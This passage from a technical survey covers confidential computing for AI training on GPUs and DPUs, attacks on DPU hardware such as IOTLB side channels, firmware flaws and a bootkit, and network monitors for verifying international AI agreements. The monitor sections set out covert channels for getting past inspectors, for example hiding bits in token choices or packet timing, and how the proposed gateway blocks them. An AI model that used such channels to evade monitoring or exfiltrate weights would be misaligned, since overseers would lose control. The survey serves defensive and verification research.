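HETEE, an earlier design, moves the GPUs out of the servers and into a central unit in each rack. PCIe switches connect the GPUs either to ordinary servers or to a secure area. A security controller manages the switches and checks each secure area before use. Small separate computers within the area run the GPU drivers and the AI software, so the servers' processors need no confidential computing features.

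*Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version, which lowered throughput by an average of 12.34% for inference and 9.87% for training. *Enabling Rack-scale Confidential Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2020) reports that the later rack-scale version had losses of at most 2.17% for inference and 0.95% for training with ResNet-152, an image-recognition network. ResNet-152 is tiny by current standards, so these figures are weak evidence about training large language models.

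Wang and colleagues point out that HETEE needs PCIe switching equipment that many servers lack and requires programs to use its special interface. Their own controller fits into a standard server, but it relies on the processor's confidential virtual machine to protect the software that HETEE moves elsewhere.

### The malicious library is inside the boundary

All these designs keep the operator's software away from the bank's data, but the malicious library runs inside the confidential virtual machine. It can still read the records and send them to the attackers over an encrypted connection, and attestation would not reveal it.

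The library could also pass records to a rogue administrator by copying them to a page of memory that the virtual machine shares with the hypervisor. Or it could encode them in a pattern of GPU commands, since the hypervisor can see the unencrypted queue positions change.

Administrators can also be inside the boundary. Schambach and colleagues warn that whoever manages Kubernetes, a widely used system for deploying programs on clusters, may be able to open a session inside a confidential virtual machine with one ordinary command. EnclaveX therefore gives decryption keys only to an approved program, not to the whole virtual machine. This adds no measurable overhead, but it would not help if the approved program contained the malicious library.

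*Erebor* (Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues, 2025) aims to confine untrusted programs within a confidential virtual machine. It is designed for a customer who sends private data to an online service but trusts neither the service's program nor the operating system it runs on. Erebor adds a small monitor to the virtual machine and removes the most sensitive powers, such as control over memory tables, from the rest of the operating system.

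The customer sends encrypted data to the monitor, which decrypts it inside a sandbox. Once the data is there, the sandboxed program can no longer call the operating system or the hypervisor. A library inside the sandbox provides the files, memory and threads it needs. When the program finishes, the monitor encrypts the result and returns it to the customer. This design blocks both direct leaks and covert ones, where the program hides data in the number or details of its system calls.

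Erebor added 4.5% to 13.2% to the running time of programs such as image processing and language models on ordinary processors. Two kinds of covert channel remain:

- **Timing:** the program can vary how long it takes to produce a result. Zhang and colleagues suggest releasing results at fixed intervals, which resembles IOValve's constant stream, but Erebor doesn't do this yet.
- **Shared processor parts:** the program can leave traces in caches and branch predictors, which the untrusted operating system can detect. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the sandbox its own cores or clearing the caches when it exits, and they acknowledge that a provable defence needs new hardware.

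The bank could not use the current version of Erebor for its job, because Erebor does not support GPUs and assumes that each request stays within one virtual machine. The bank's GPUs exchange gradients across six servers throughout the job. Supporting this job would require opening the sandbox to frequent GPU commands and network messages, both of which could carry signals out of it.

### Combining a confidential GPU with a DPU guard

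The two approaches are compatible in principle. The bank could still start its servers through an IOValve DPU, but add a hypervisor to the host's software and run the training job in a confidential virtual machine. The virtual machine would encrypt each message for its partner and place it in IOValve's send ring on a shared page, where the DPU can fetch it. IOValve moves only fixed-size blocks, so the DPU would not need to read the message. The DPU would encrypt the block again and send it on schedule.

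The DPU would still close the timing channel on the network, and the library could not contact an unapproved server. But the data would take an even longer route, because IOValve's three transfers would replace step 4 in the table. The total would be nine copies, four encryptions and four decryptions.

This combination would add little protection against software, because IOValve already confines everything on the host, including the hypervisor. It would help against a technician who taps the server's memory or PCIe bus, an attack that IOValve alone does not address. However, the library could still expose records to the technician by copying them to an unencrypted shared page.

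TDISP could make the combination more practical by letting the virtual machine accept the DPU as a trusted device. The DPU might then fetch gradients directly from GPU memory into its own memory and send them at fixed intervals. That would remove the staging buffers and prevent the library from accessing the network buffers, but the DPU's memory would still have to handle all the traffic. None of the systems described here does this yet.

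## Attacks on the DPU and on the hardware it shares with the host

Any design that trusts a DPU fails if an attacker takes over the DPU, and researchers have found serious flaws in several commercial cards.

### Programs that share a card

A cloud operator can run several customers' programs on one card. These programs, called network functions, inspect or change packets, as a firewall does. *SmartNIC Security Isolation in the Cloud with S-NIC* (Zhou, Wilkening and colleagues, 2024) examines how well three commercial cards keep these programs apart.

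Zhou and colleagues found almost no separation between functions on Marvell's LiquidIO. One of the card's two modes has no operating system kernel, so every function runs with full privileges and can read or write any address in the card's memory. They ran an address translator on one core and a malicious function on another, and the malicious function corrupted the translator's packets. The other mode runs Linux on the card and can block such direct access, but it does not protect the functions from a faulty or malicious kernel.

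Netronome's Agilio has up to 120 cores for network functions. The cores use raw physical addresses, without the page tables that normally keep programs out of each other's memory. They also share encryption hardware. When one core uses it, the others may wait longer, so a function can detect whether functions on other cores are encrypting anything.

Zhou and colleagues considered BlueField the best isolated of the commercial cards. It uses TrustZone, an Arm processor feature that divides memory into a normal part and a secure part. Programs in the normal part cannot access the secure part, where a network function can keep its sensitive code. But the secure part's operating system can read everything, and the functions still compete for the memory bus, so one function can infer what another is doing from delays on the bus.

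S-NIC, the proposed remedy, is a hardware design that gives each function its own cores, packet queues, accelerators and cache space. Hardware checks on every core keep other functions, and even the card's operating system, out of each function's memory. Each function also gets a fixed share of the memory bus, so a busy function cannot slow down the others.

In simulations, S-NIC reduced the functions' throughput by less than 1.7%. It would make the chip up to 8.89% larger and increase its power use by up to 11.45%. Operators move network functions onto cards partly to save money, and S-NIC would preserve 91.6% of that saving. These overheads are modest, but Zhou and colleagues did not build the hardware, and their security claims assume that it has no bugs.

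IOValve prevents attacks from other tenants on the DPU by allowing only one tenant to use it. The bank chooses every program that runs on top of NVIDIA's software, so no other tenant's program can read the bank's keys or slow its packets. A bug in one of the bank's programs can still expose the others, as Zhou and colleagues point out for cards that run only one owner's software.

S-NIC's reserved bandwidth would help even with a single tenant. Data arriving from the host at full speed might delay outgoing packets, because both use the DPU's memory, and IOValve's congestion tests did not determine whether this happens. Guaranteeing outgoing packets a share of the memory bus should prevent it.

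A provider's DPU often runs several services at once. NVIDIA's July 2026 deployment guide for zero-trust mode puts a routing service and the monitoring program Argus on the same BlueField-3 DPU. The provider controls both, so neither is deliberately hostile, but the router handles packets from untrusted sources and Argus can read the host's memory. If an attacker exploited a bug in the router and the DPU failed to keep the two services apart, the attacker could use Argus's access to read data on the host, such as a bank's records.

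### Spying through the IOMMU

Even a DPU without vulnerabilities shares hardware with the host, such as the IOMMU and its cache of recent address translations, the IOTLB. Devices assigned to different virtual machines can share this cache.

*DEVIOUS*, which Kim, Park and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023, describes an attack that exploits this sharing. The attacker's device first accesses enough memory to fill part of the cache. When the victim's device then uses new addresses, their translations push out some of the attacker's. The attacker repeats the original accesses and times them. A slow access means the IOMMU had to look up the address again, which reveals that the victim's device was active.

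Intel had not published the structure of this cache, so Kim and colleagues worked it out on a Xeon Silver 4316 server processor. They sent single RDMA reads to the server through BlueField-2 cards and counted the cache misses with the processor's own performance counters. The last column below follows from their results:

| Page size | Groups | Entries per group | Total entries | Memory covered |
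|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kilobytes | 32 | 8 | 256 | 1 megabyte |
| 2 megabytes | 16 | 8 | 128 | 256 megabytes |

This is more than the 64 entries in the older measurements that Emmerich and colleagues cite, but still small compared with the buffers of a training job. The cache is also predictable, because the address alone determines the group and each new entry replaces the least recently used one. An attacker therefore needs only eight pages to fill a group. From the timing, the attacker can tell when the victim's device is active and roughly which pages it uses, but cannot read the data.

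Kim and colleagues used a GPU in one virtual machine to measure the timing of keystrokes in a remote login session on another. They also used an RNIC to attack a server from a different machine, inferring which data a victim accessed in a storage system and which websites a victim visited. Neither attack disturbs the processor's ordinary caches, so defences that monitor those caches do not detect them.

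They also used a GPU to send hidden messages from one virtual machine to another. This matters more to the bank because, if its job ran in a virtual machine next to a stranger's, the malicious library could pass records to the stranger through the IOTLB. The library would not send any packets, so security checks on the network card would not detect the leak.

How far the attack applies to the designs discussed so far depends mainly on who shares the server and whether the IOMMU translates addresses:

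| Setup | Exposure to this attack |
|---|---|
| Nitro server divided among several customers | Possible if their devices share an IOTLB |
| Bare-metal server with the IOMMU off or passing addresses through, as GPUDirect RDMA and Argus require | Little or nothing to observe |
| Bare-metal server with full address translation | No neighbour on the same server, but a remote machine that may send RDMA requests could time them |
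| IOValve | Remote RDMA requests reach only the DPU's memory, and the fixed schedule hides delays in copying from the host |
| Confidential virtual machine with a trusted GPU and network card | Possible if another customer shares the IOTLB, because encryption does not hide timing |

AWS's rule against sharing processor cores would not close this channel, because the IOTLB is outside the cores. An operator could attach different customers' devices to separate IOMMUs, if the server has more than one. For a GPU training job, renting the whole server is simpler.

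### Flaws that a host could reach

NVIDIA's security bulletins for its network products list each flaw with a public identifier, called a CVE number, and usually a severity score out of 10. Several flaws from 2025 and 2026 could have let a host, or a virtual machine on it, attack the card.

Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026) lists a flaw with a severity score of 9.0 in the command interface of BlueField and ConnectX cards. The attacker needs access to a virtual function, one of the virtual network cards that a physical card can be split into. Crafted input could make the card write outside the intended memory and then run the attacker's code. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a second flaw in the same words. NVIDIA published both on 1 July 2026.

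A malicious library with root could probably have exploited these flaws even in zero-trust mode, because the host can normally still create virtual functions. In a design like Astra, where the tenant uses the same cards that enforce the operator's rules, code running on a card might be able to bypass those rules. An IOValve host has no network functions, so it should not have been able to reach either flaw.

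Hiding the network card helps less if the DPU offers the host an emulated one. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* reports a flaw, also scored 9.0, in BlueField-3's Virtio-Net software. An ordinary user of a virtual machine could send the software a malicious message that wrote data to the wrong place in memory, and then run code. NVIDIA found the flaw itself, released fixes in July 2026 and knew of no attacks.

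Any mediated design exposes some of the DPU's software to the host in this way, which supports IOValve's choice of a very simple interface.

Two earlier flaws affected the cards' management interface. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23256* (2025) describes one from September 2025, with a severity score of 8.7, that let an attacker with "local access" change BlueField's configuration without proper authorization. heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* called it the most dangerous flaw in that month's bulletin and reported no known attacks. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23299* (2025) describes the other, from October, which let someone with high privileges run code on BlueField and ConnectX cards.

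Neither description specifies whether the attacker starts on the host or on the DPU's Arm cores. If an attacker on the host could use the September flaw, they might have changed settings that zero-trust mode was supposed to protect. Operators should assume an attacker can start on the host until NVIDIA rules it out.

The September bulletin also covers DOCA. An advisory from the UAE Cyber Security Council lists a DOCA flaw, CVE-2025-23257, in a package for Debian Linux. The flaw therefore affects machines where an administrator has installed that package, which may or may not include the DPU.

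Fixes can take months to reach servers. Dell's *DSA-2026-121* (2026) offers corrected ConnectX firmware for the October flaw, but it appeared on 3 March 2026, more than four months after the flaw became public. Dell does not supply the corresponding updates for BlueField-2 and BlueField-3, so owners have to get them from NVIDIA. In zero-trust mode the host cannot update the card's firmware, so the operator needs a working update process on the DPU's side.

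### Attacks before the operating system starts

An attacker who controls the DPU's startup can take over the card before any of its protections are running. In the 2026 talk *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, Lyakhov and Michael bypass a BlueField-3's secure boot, which should allow only signed software to start. They use the bypass to build what they call the first known DPU bootkit, malware that loads before the operating system. They then use DMA to attack the host's memory from the DPU.

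Their summary does not specify what access an attacker needs to install the bootkit. If access to the host's RShim device is enough, zero-trust mode would block the installation. If the attacker has to log in to the Arm cores, they would first need the DPU's password or another flaw.

The bootkit would be a serious problem for IOValve because the bank sends its keys only after an attestation report shows the approved software. A measurement taken before the malicious code runs might still reveal the change, but a later one could come from software the attacker already controls. The bank should therefore ask whether the report would detect the bootkit.

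An attacker's move from the DPU to the host matters more for the provider's designs. On a server set up for GPUDirect RDMA, an intruder on the DPU could use that feature to read the bank's records, unless a confidential virtual machine kept them encrypted.

Lyakhov works for Eclypsium, which sells defences against such attacks. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) presents a joint demonstration by Eclypsium and NVIDIA of how compromised infrastructure can alter a model's reasoning. However, Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, identifies the host as the easiest target.

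### The management computer as a way around the DPU

A server's BMC can also undermine the DPU, for example by restoring the host's access to the RShim if the card trusts the BMC. *LightsOut* (2026), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, points out that the standard command channel from the host to the BMC does not authenticate the host. A malicious library with root could therefore send commands to the BMC, though it might need a flaw in the BMC to do more than that.

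NVIDIA reports that its security team found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC software and wrote nine working exploits. Attackers have also used BMCs in practice. *LightsOut* lists malware from 2021 that infected iLO4, a BMC for HP servers.

A BMC can also connect to a network. The chip that *LightsOut* shows can use its own network connection or one that it shares with the server. If the library took over a BMC connected to the operator's management network, it could send out the bank's records without going through the DPU. AWS's firewall in front of the BMC can block this route. Connecting the BMC to the DPU by cable, as IOValve does, should also block it if the BMC has no other network connection and the DPU forwards nothing from the BMC.

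The software that manages a cluster can have flaws too. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports 14 vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller, which automates the management of bare-metal servers. The worst, with a severity score of 9.8, was that the program contained hard-coded login credentials. Another left an important function without authentication. NVIDIA fixed them in version 2.0 in September 2026. A tenant's host should have no connection to this software, so an operator who kept the management network properly separate would have been much safer.

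### How much code the bank has to trust

IOValve's own trusted code is under 2,000 lines, but it runs on Linux. Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *TNIC* that a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor relies on at least two million lines of Linux kernel code. If the DPU's kernel is about as large, it is roughly a thousand times the size of IOValve's code.

A hostile host can reach only a small part of this code, so its size alone exaggerates the risk. Both of the July 2026 disclosures with scores of 9.0 concern parts that handle requests from the host or its virtual machines. Removing those interfaces protects the DPU more than deleting kernel code that the host cannot reach. But an attacker on the network or with access to the management port can reach other parts.

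TNIC goes further by treating most of the card's software as untrusted. Giantsidi and colleagues put a small security module into a programmable network card, between the hardware that fetches data from the host and the hardware that runs RDMA. They assume that an attacker may control the host's operating system, network software and applications, and may try to reprogram the card.

The module provides two guarantees. *Transferable authentication* means that anyone who receives a message, even from a third party, can check which server originally sent it. *Non-equivocation* means that a server cannot make conflicting statements to different servers.

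The module enforces both with secret keys and counters that the host cannot change:

1. The sending module combines the message with the next counter value and the card's identity, then uses a secret key to calculate a short authentication code.
2. The card sends the message and its code by RDMA.
3. The receiving module calculates the code again with the same key and checks that the counter has the value it expects.
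4. If both match, it passes the message to the host.

Suppose a compromised server reports that training step 40 succeeded, and its card numbers this message 12. The counter then moves to 13, so the server cannot later produce a valid message 12 that reports a failure. The receiver would also notice if the server replayed an old message.

With both of these guarantees, a system needs only 2*f* + 1 servers to keep working when *f* of them send false messages, instead of the 3*f* + 1 it would usually need. For example, tolerating one such server takes three servers instead of four.

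Giantsidi and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, to prove that TNIC's protocols and its procedures for starting a card and attesting it remotely have the intended security properties. These proofs do not show that the circuit implements the design correctly. TNIC's users must still trust the card's manufacturer, its supply chain, and the company and tools that turn the design into a working circuit.

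TNIC requires a special programmable card, and the sender must attach an authentication code to every message for the receiver to check. Its latency was still three to five times lower than that of network software running in protected environments on Intel and AMD processors, and it raised the throughput of complete distributed systems by up to six times. The slowdown relative to ordinary RDMA matters more for a training job, but those comparisons don't measure it.

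TNIC would not stop the malicious library from leaking the bank's records. It lets recipients check who sent a message and whether the sender contradicted itself, but it does not restrict where messages go or who can read them. The library could send records in correctly authenticated messages or encode them in the timing of those messages. It could also corrupt the model by sending the same false gradients to every server, which would not count as equivocation.

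But the approach would suit IOValve, whose regularizer has a similarly simple job. A small hardware module could hold the encryption keys and the list of permitted partners, and send fixed-size messages on schedule. If the module also controlled the DPU's management port, an intruder who took over Linux on the DPU could read the records but not send them out, much like the library on the host.

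## Network monitors for AI agreements: when the data centre's owner is the adversary

The designs so far mostly assume that whoever controls the building will not tamper with the hardware. Inspectors enforcing an international agreement on AI cannot assume this. Suppose two rival states agree that their large data centres will run only declared AI models, and that each may inspect the other's sites. The owner of an inspected data centre controls the servers, the cabling, the staff and every DPU, and its government may be helping it cheat. The owner also has reason to distrust the inspector, whose equipment could steal its models and its customers' data.

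*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in April 2026, proposes a monitor for cases where the data centre's owner is the adversary. The monitor treats everything inside the cluster as untrusted and records what crosses the boundary.

### Committing to traffic without revealing it

A *network tap* is a device that copies the traffic on a cable. The proposal puts taps on every cable that carries information between the cluster and the outside world. Sending the copies to the inspector would expose the owner's secrets, so the taps send only hashes. A hash is a short number, here 32 bytes, calculated from a block of data. Changing one bit of the data changes the hash completely, and nobody can recover the data from the hash. The inspector stores the hashes, and the owner must keep the data.

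The inspector can then challenge any hash, even months later:

1. The inspector picks a hash and asks for the data behind it.
2. The owner enters the data into a closed verification facility, along with the prompts and settings that produced it.
3. The facility hashes the data again. If the result differs, or the owner has no data to offer, the owner has failed the challenge.
4. The facility reruns the declared model on the same prompts and checks that it gives the same answers.

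Suppose each hash covers 150 network packets, each packet carries one token, and two prompts produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. To meet a challenge, the owner must supply both prompts and both answers.

The inspector needs few challenges. If a share *p* of the hashes hides something, *n* random challenges find at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 1%, 300 challenges find at least one 95% of the time, however large the cluster is. Passed challenges also show how much of the cluster's computing time the declared work used, which leaves less room for secret work.

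Storage is affordable. For 100,000 GPUs producing 200 million tokens per second, the owner would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate is deliberately high because it assumes that every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of formatting.

One-token packets would also endanger the owner's secrets. If each hash covered one token and predictable formatting, the inspector could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance and look up the token that matches each hash. Hashing 100 packets together prevents this.

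### The Secure Gateway Device

Hashing has a blind spot, because some features of network traffic are legitimately random or accidental. A rerun cannot reproduce them, so the owner could use them to carry a message. The proposal therefore adds a Secure Gateway Device, which removes these features as traffic passes through. It sits just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic, and it works in this order:

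1. **Coin flips.** The device needs random numbers that neither side controls. The owner's and the inspector's equipment each commit to a number, then reveal it, and the device combines the two. If one side has 1011 and the other 0110, the result has a 1 wherever they differ, which gives 1101. The device prepares these numbers in advance so that packets don't have to wait for them.
2. **Header scrubbing.** The device overwrites the free fields in packet headers with the random numbers and sets padding to zero. One such field is the source port, a number that a computer picks when it opens a connection. The choice can carry about 15 bits per connection. The device remembers each replacement, at roughly 200 bytes per connection, so that replies still reach the right program.
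3. **Re-timing.** The device holds packets back and releases them on a fixed schedule, much as IOValve does.
4. **Hashing.** The inspector's processor hashes the packets' contents and sends the hashes out over a separate fibre.
5. **Re-timing the hashes.** The owner's equipment forwards the hashes on its own schedule, so the inspector's processor cannot leak secrets through their timing.

The two sides never have to trust the same processor in this chain. Passive splitters, in which two glass fibres are fused together, give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends. The owner recalculates the hashes to confirm that nothing else is leaving, and the inspector confirms that the owner's equipment forwarded them unchanged. Both sides can examine a splitter under a microscope, which is much easier than proving that a chip has no hidden circuits. Cankaya notes in *A System Overview for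 Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that researchers tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics for nuclear inspections and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

Some channels would survive the gateway:

| What the owner could vary | Estimated capacity | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's choice of words | 40 megabits per second from 200,000 GPUs | Exact reruns |
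| The number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | 19 bits per window on a 100-gigabit link | A fixed number per connection |
| The order of packets from different connections | Potentially very high | A fixed order |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1 kilobit per day | Checks for suspicious failure rates |

The most serious weakness is that the choice of tokens can carry hidden data. GPUs round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group their work, so a rerun sometimes produces a different token. If the inspector tolerates such differences, the owner can hide about 0.1 bit in each token. At full use, that would be enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

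Exact reruns would close this channel, but the owner would have to log details such as how many requests the GPUs processed together, and the facility would have to imitate the GPUs' rounding. Cankaya has done this for Qwen3 4B, a small model, with software not yet optimized for speed. Until it works for large models, the gateway cannot support the claim that no secret results leave the cluster.

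The gateway also does nothing to stop hidden messages entering the cluster, for example in users' prompts. An owner could send secret instructions that way, even if getting the results out was hard.

### Side channels around the taps

A perfect gateway is useless if data can leave by another route. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, surveys those routes in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). Cankaya wrote the survey in three weeks from published research. It is not an independent check on the gateway proposal, because Cankaya is also that proposal's first author.

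The survey assumes a *covert adversary*, an owner who accepts monitoring but exploits any gap where the risk of getting caught is low. In ordinary security, one successful break-in defeats the defender. This assumption favours the inspector instead, because the owner loses once any attempt is detected. The inspector can keep adding different kinds of detectors until cheating is no longer worth the risk.

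The survey also accepts a leak of a few kilobits per second. At 5 kilobits per second, copying a 70-billion-parameter model with one-byte weights would take more than three years. A channel with bandwidth *B* carries at most *B* × log₂(1 + signal/noise) bits per second, so the inspector can reduce the leak by weakening the signal, adding noise or both. Holding a one-gigahertz channel to one kilobit per second requires noise about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal.

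| Route | Main defences | The survey's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Radio and light through the air | Metal enclosures, jammers and listening antennas | Adequate in combination |
| Optical fibre, hidden or misused | Inspections, and equipment that converts light to electrical signals and back | Adequate, but most expensive for training clusters |
| Power cables | Filters and added electrical noise | Filters alone leave low frequencies open |
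| Sound through air, racks and floors | Air gaps, vibration isolation and sensors | Adequate |
| Cooling water and its pipes | A tank where the water falls through air, and electrical grounding | Adequate |
| Parts hidden deep inside the hardware | X-rays and random dismantling | Uncertain |
| People carrying devices in or out | Guards, cameras and surprise inspections | Necessary for every other defence |

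The survey leaves out heat and magnetism because they carry too little data. Inspectors can still use their own sensors despite the jammers, because they know the noise pattern and can subtract it, or can pause the jammers at moments the owner can't predict.

MIRI estimates that the equipment costs $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight racks, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price, excluding guards and inspections. Dismantling ten racks would cost tens of millions of dollars each time.

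The tolerated leak looks too generous for some agreements. At 16 bits per token, 5 kilobits per second carries about 27 million tokens a day. That is too little for training a model across several sites, but enough for AI agents working on a secret research problem to report all their conclusions. The survey suggests regularly wiping the machines' memory as an extra defence, which would make it harder to keep a secret model running.

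### A monitor at the edge or a DPU in every server

A DPU looks like an attractive alternative because many clusters already have them. NVIDIA describes BlueField as built into every compute node of an AI data centre. The table compares the two for 200,000 GPUs, in servers of eight:

| | Monitor at the edge | DPU in every server |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the guard | The inspector supplies the hashing equipment, and the owner checks its output | The data centre's owner |
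| Physical access | In the owner's building, but at a few points that guards can watch | Inside servers that the owner's technicians open for repairs |
| Devices needed | About 150 hashing chips and 300 optical transceivers | At least 25,000 DPUs |
| Traffic between servers | Not seen | Seen if it passes through the DPU |

Cankaya's figures for the edge, from *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, allow for 100 times the expected traffic. The parts would cost about $885,000, or roughly 0.01% of the data centre's cost. The number of devices could be higher, since the gateway's designers expect to split the work among many smaller units, perhaps one for each group of racks.

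The last row shows the DPU's one real advantage. A monitor at the edge can detect the results of a secret training run when they leave, but not the run itself. Moving the gateway inside the cluster would not solve this, because its delays would make training far too slow. An AllReduce around a ring of 1,024 servers has 2,046 steps, so a 10-millisecond delay at each step would add about 20 seconds.

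Passive taps could copy a random sample of the traffic between servers without delaying it. Cankaya estimates that they would cost 0.2% to 1.5% of the data centre's total cost. These taps work on optical fibre, but the GPUs within a rack increasingly communicate over copper, which is much harder to tap. A Google cluster can connect more than 9,000 chips before its traffic reaches the outermost level of the network, so taps placed only at that level could miss an entire frontier training run. DPUs don't fully solve this problem either, because NVLink traffic bypasses them and, in a design like Astra, they receive only statistics about the remaining traffic.

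### What a DPU would have to prove

The owner could bypass the DPU with a second network card, replace it with a modified DPU, or extract its signing key and forge its attestation reports.

*Attestable Audit* (2026), which proposes checking AI workloads inside protected hardware, concludes from the TEE.fail attack that nobody with an incentive to cheat should have physical access to the machine that produces the evidence. It recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud company, host that machine. An inspector can't follow that advice with a DPU, because the DPU has to sit in the suspect's own server.

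For a DPU to serve as the inspector's guard, four things would have to hold:

- **The key stays in the device.** Not even someone with the DPU on a laboratory bench could extract it. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest identifying GPUs by physical differences between chips instead of stored keys. Their method recognized up to 100% of GPUs in small tests, but an inspector would need the same for DPUs, and proof that nobody can imitate the differences.
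- **The chip contains no backdoor.** Both states would have to believe this about every company in the supply chain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear what would produce such confidence and that the work might take years.
- **The report describes the present.** *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) asks AI chips to sign measurements collected at startup, so that a remote party need not trust the host. An inspector would also need evidence that nobody had changed the DPU's software since then.
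- **There is no other way out.** The SL5 standard also requires AI chips to authenticate one another before exchanging data. If GPUs likewise refused any unapproved network card, a second card would be less useful, but the inspector would then have to trust the GPUs.

Sealed server cases would help with the first and last of these. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers still have to design. Cankaya doubts that seals alone will hold against a capable state in the near future and assumes continuous physical monitoring. The edge monitor also needs that physical monitoring, but the inspector has far fewer devices to protect. With guards already in the building, DPUs could still add useful evidence about traffic between servers, as long as the inspector did not rely on the DPUs alone.

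### What exists and what is only proposed

Nobody has built the Secure Gateway Device. Its designers have a simulation in Python that handles about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Several of the parts exist separately:

| Part | Status |
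|---|---|
| Fibre splitters and hardware taps | On sale, and the German stock exchange has used 60 tap devices to record trading traffic |
| Header scrubbing and re-timing | Researchers built NetWarden on a programmable switch, but it requires trust in that switch |
| The same functions wired permanently into a chip without software | Not built |
| Verification facility | Proposed, with three sets of computers that must agree before any result leaves |
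| Shielded rooms and power filters | On sale for protecting secrets, but largely hand-made and untested for this purpose around AI racks |
| A DPU that a rival state could trust | Not built |

The stock exchange is an encouraging precedent because traders also have reasons to hide what they do, although a trader does not own the exchange's building. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around technical monitors of this kind until research and testing advance substantially, and they recommend combining them with whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. A small first test of the gateway could use one server answering prompts, one gateway and one verification server, with a team of attackers trying to get data past them.
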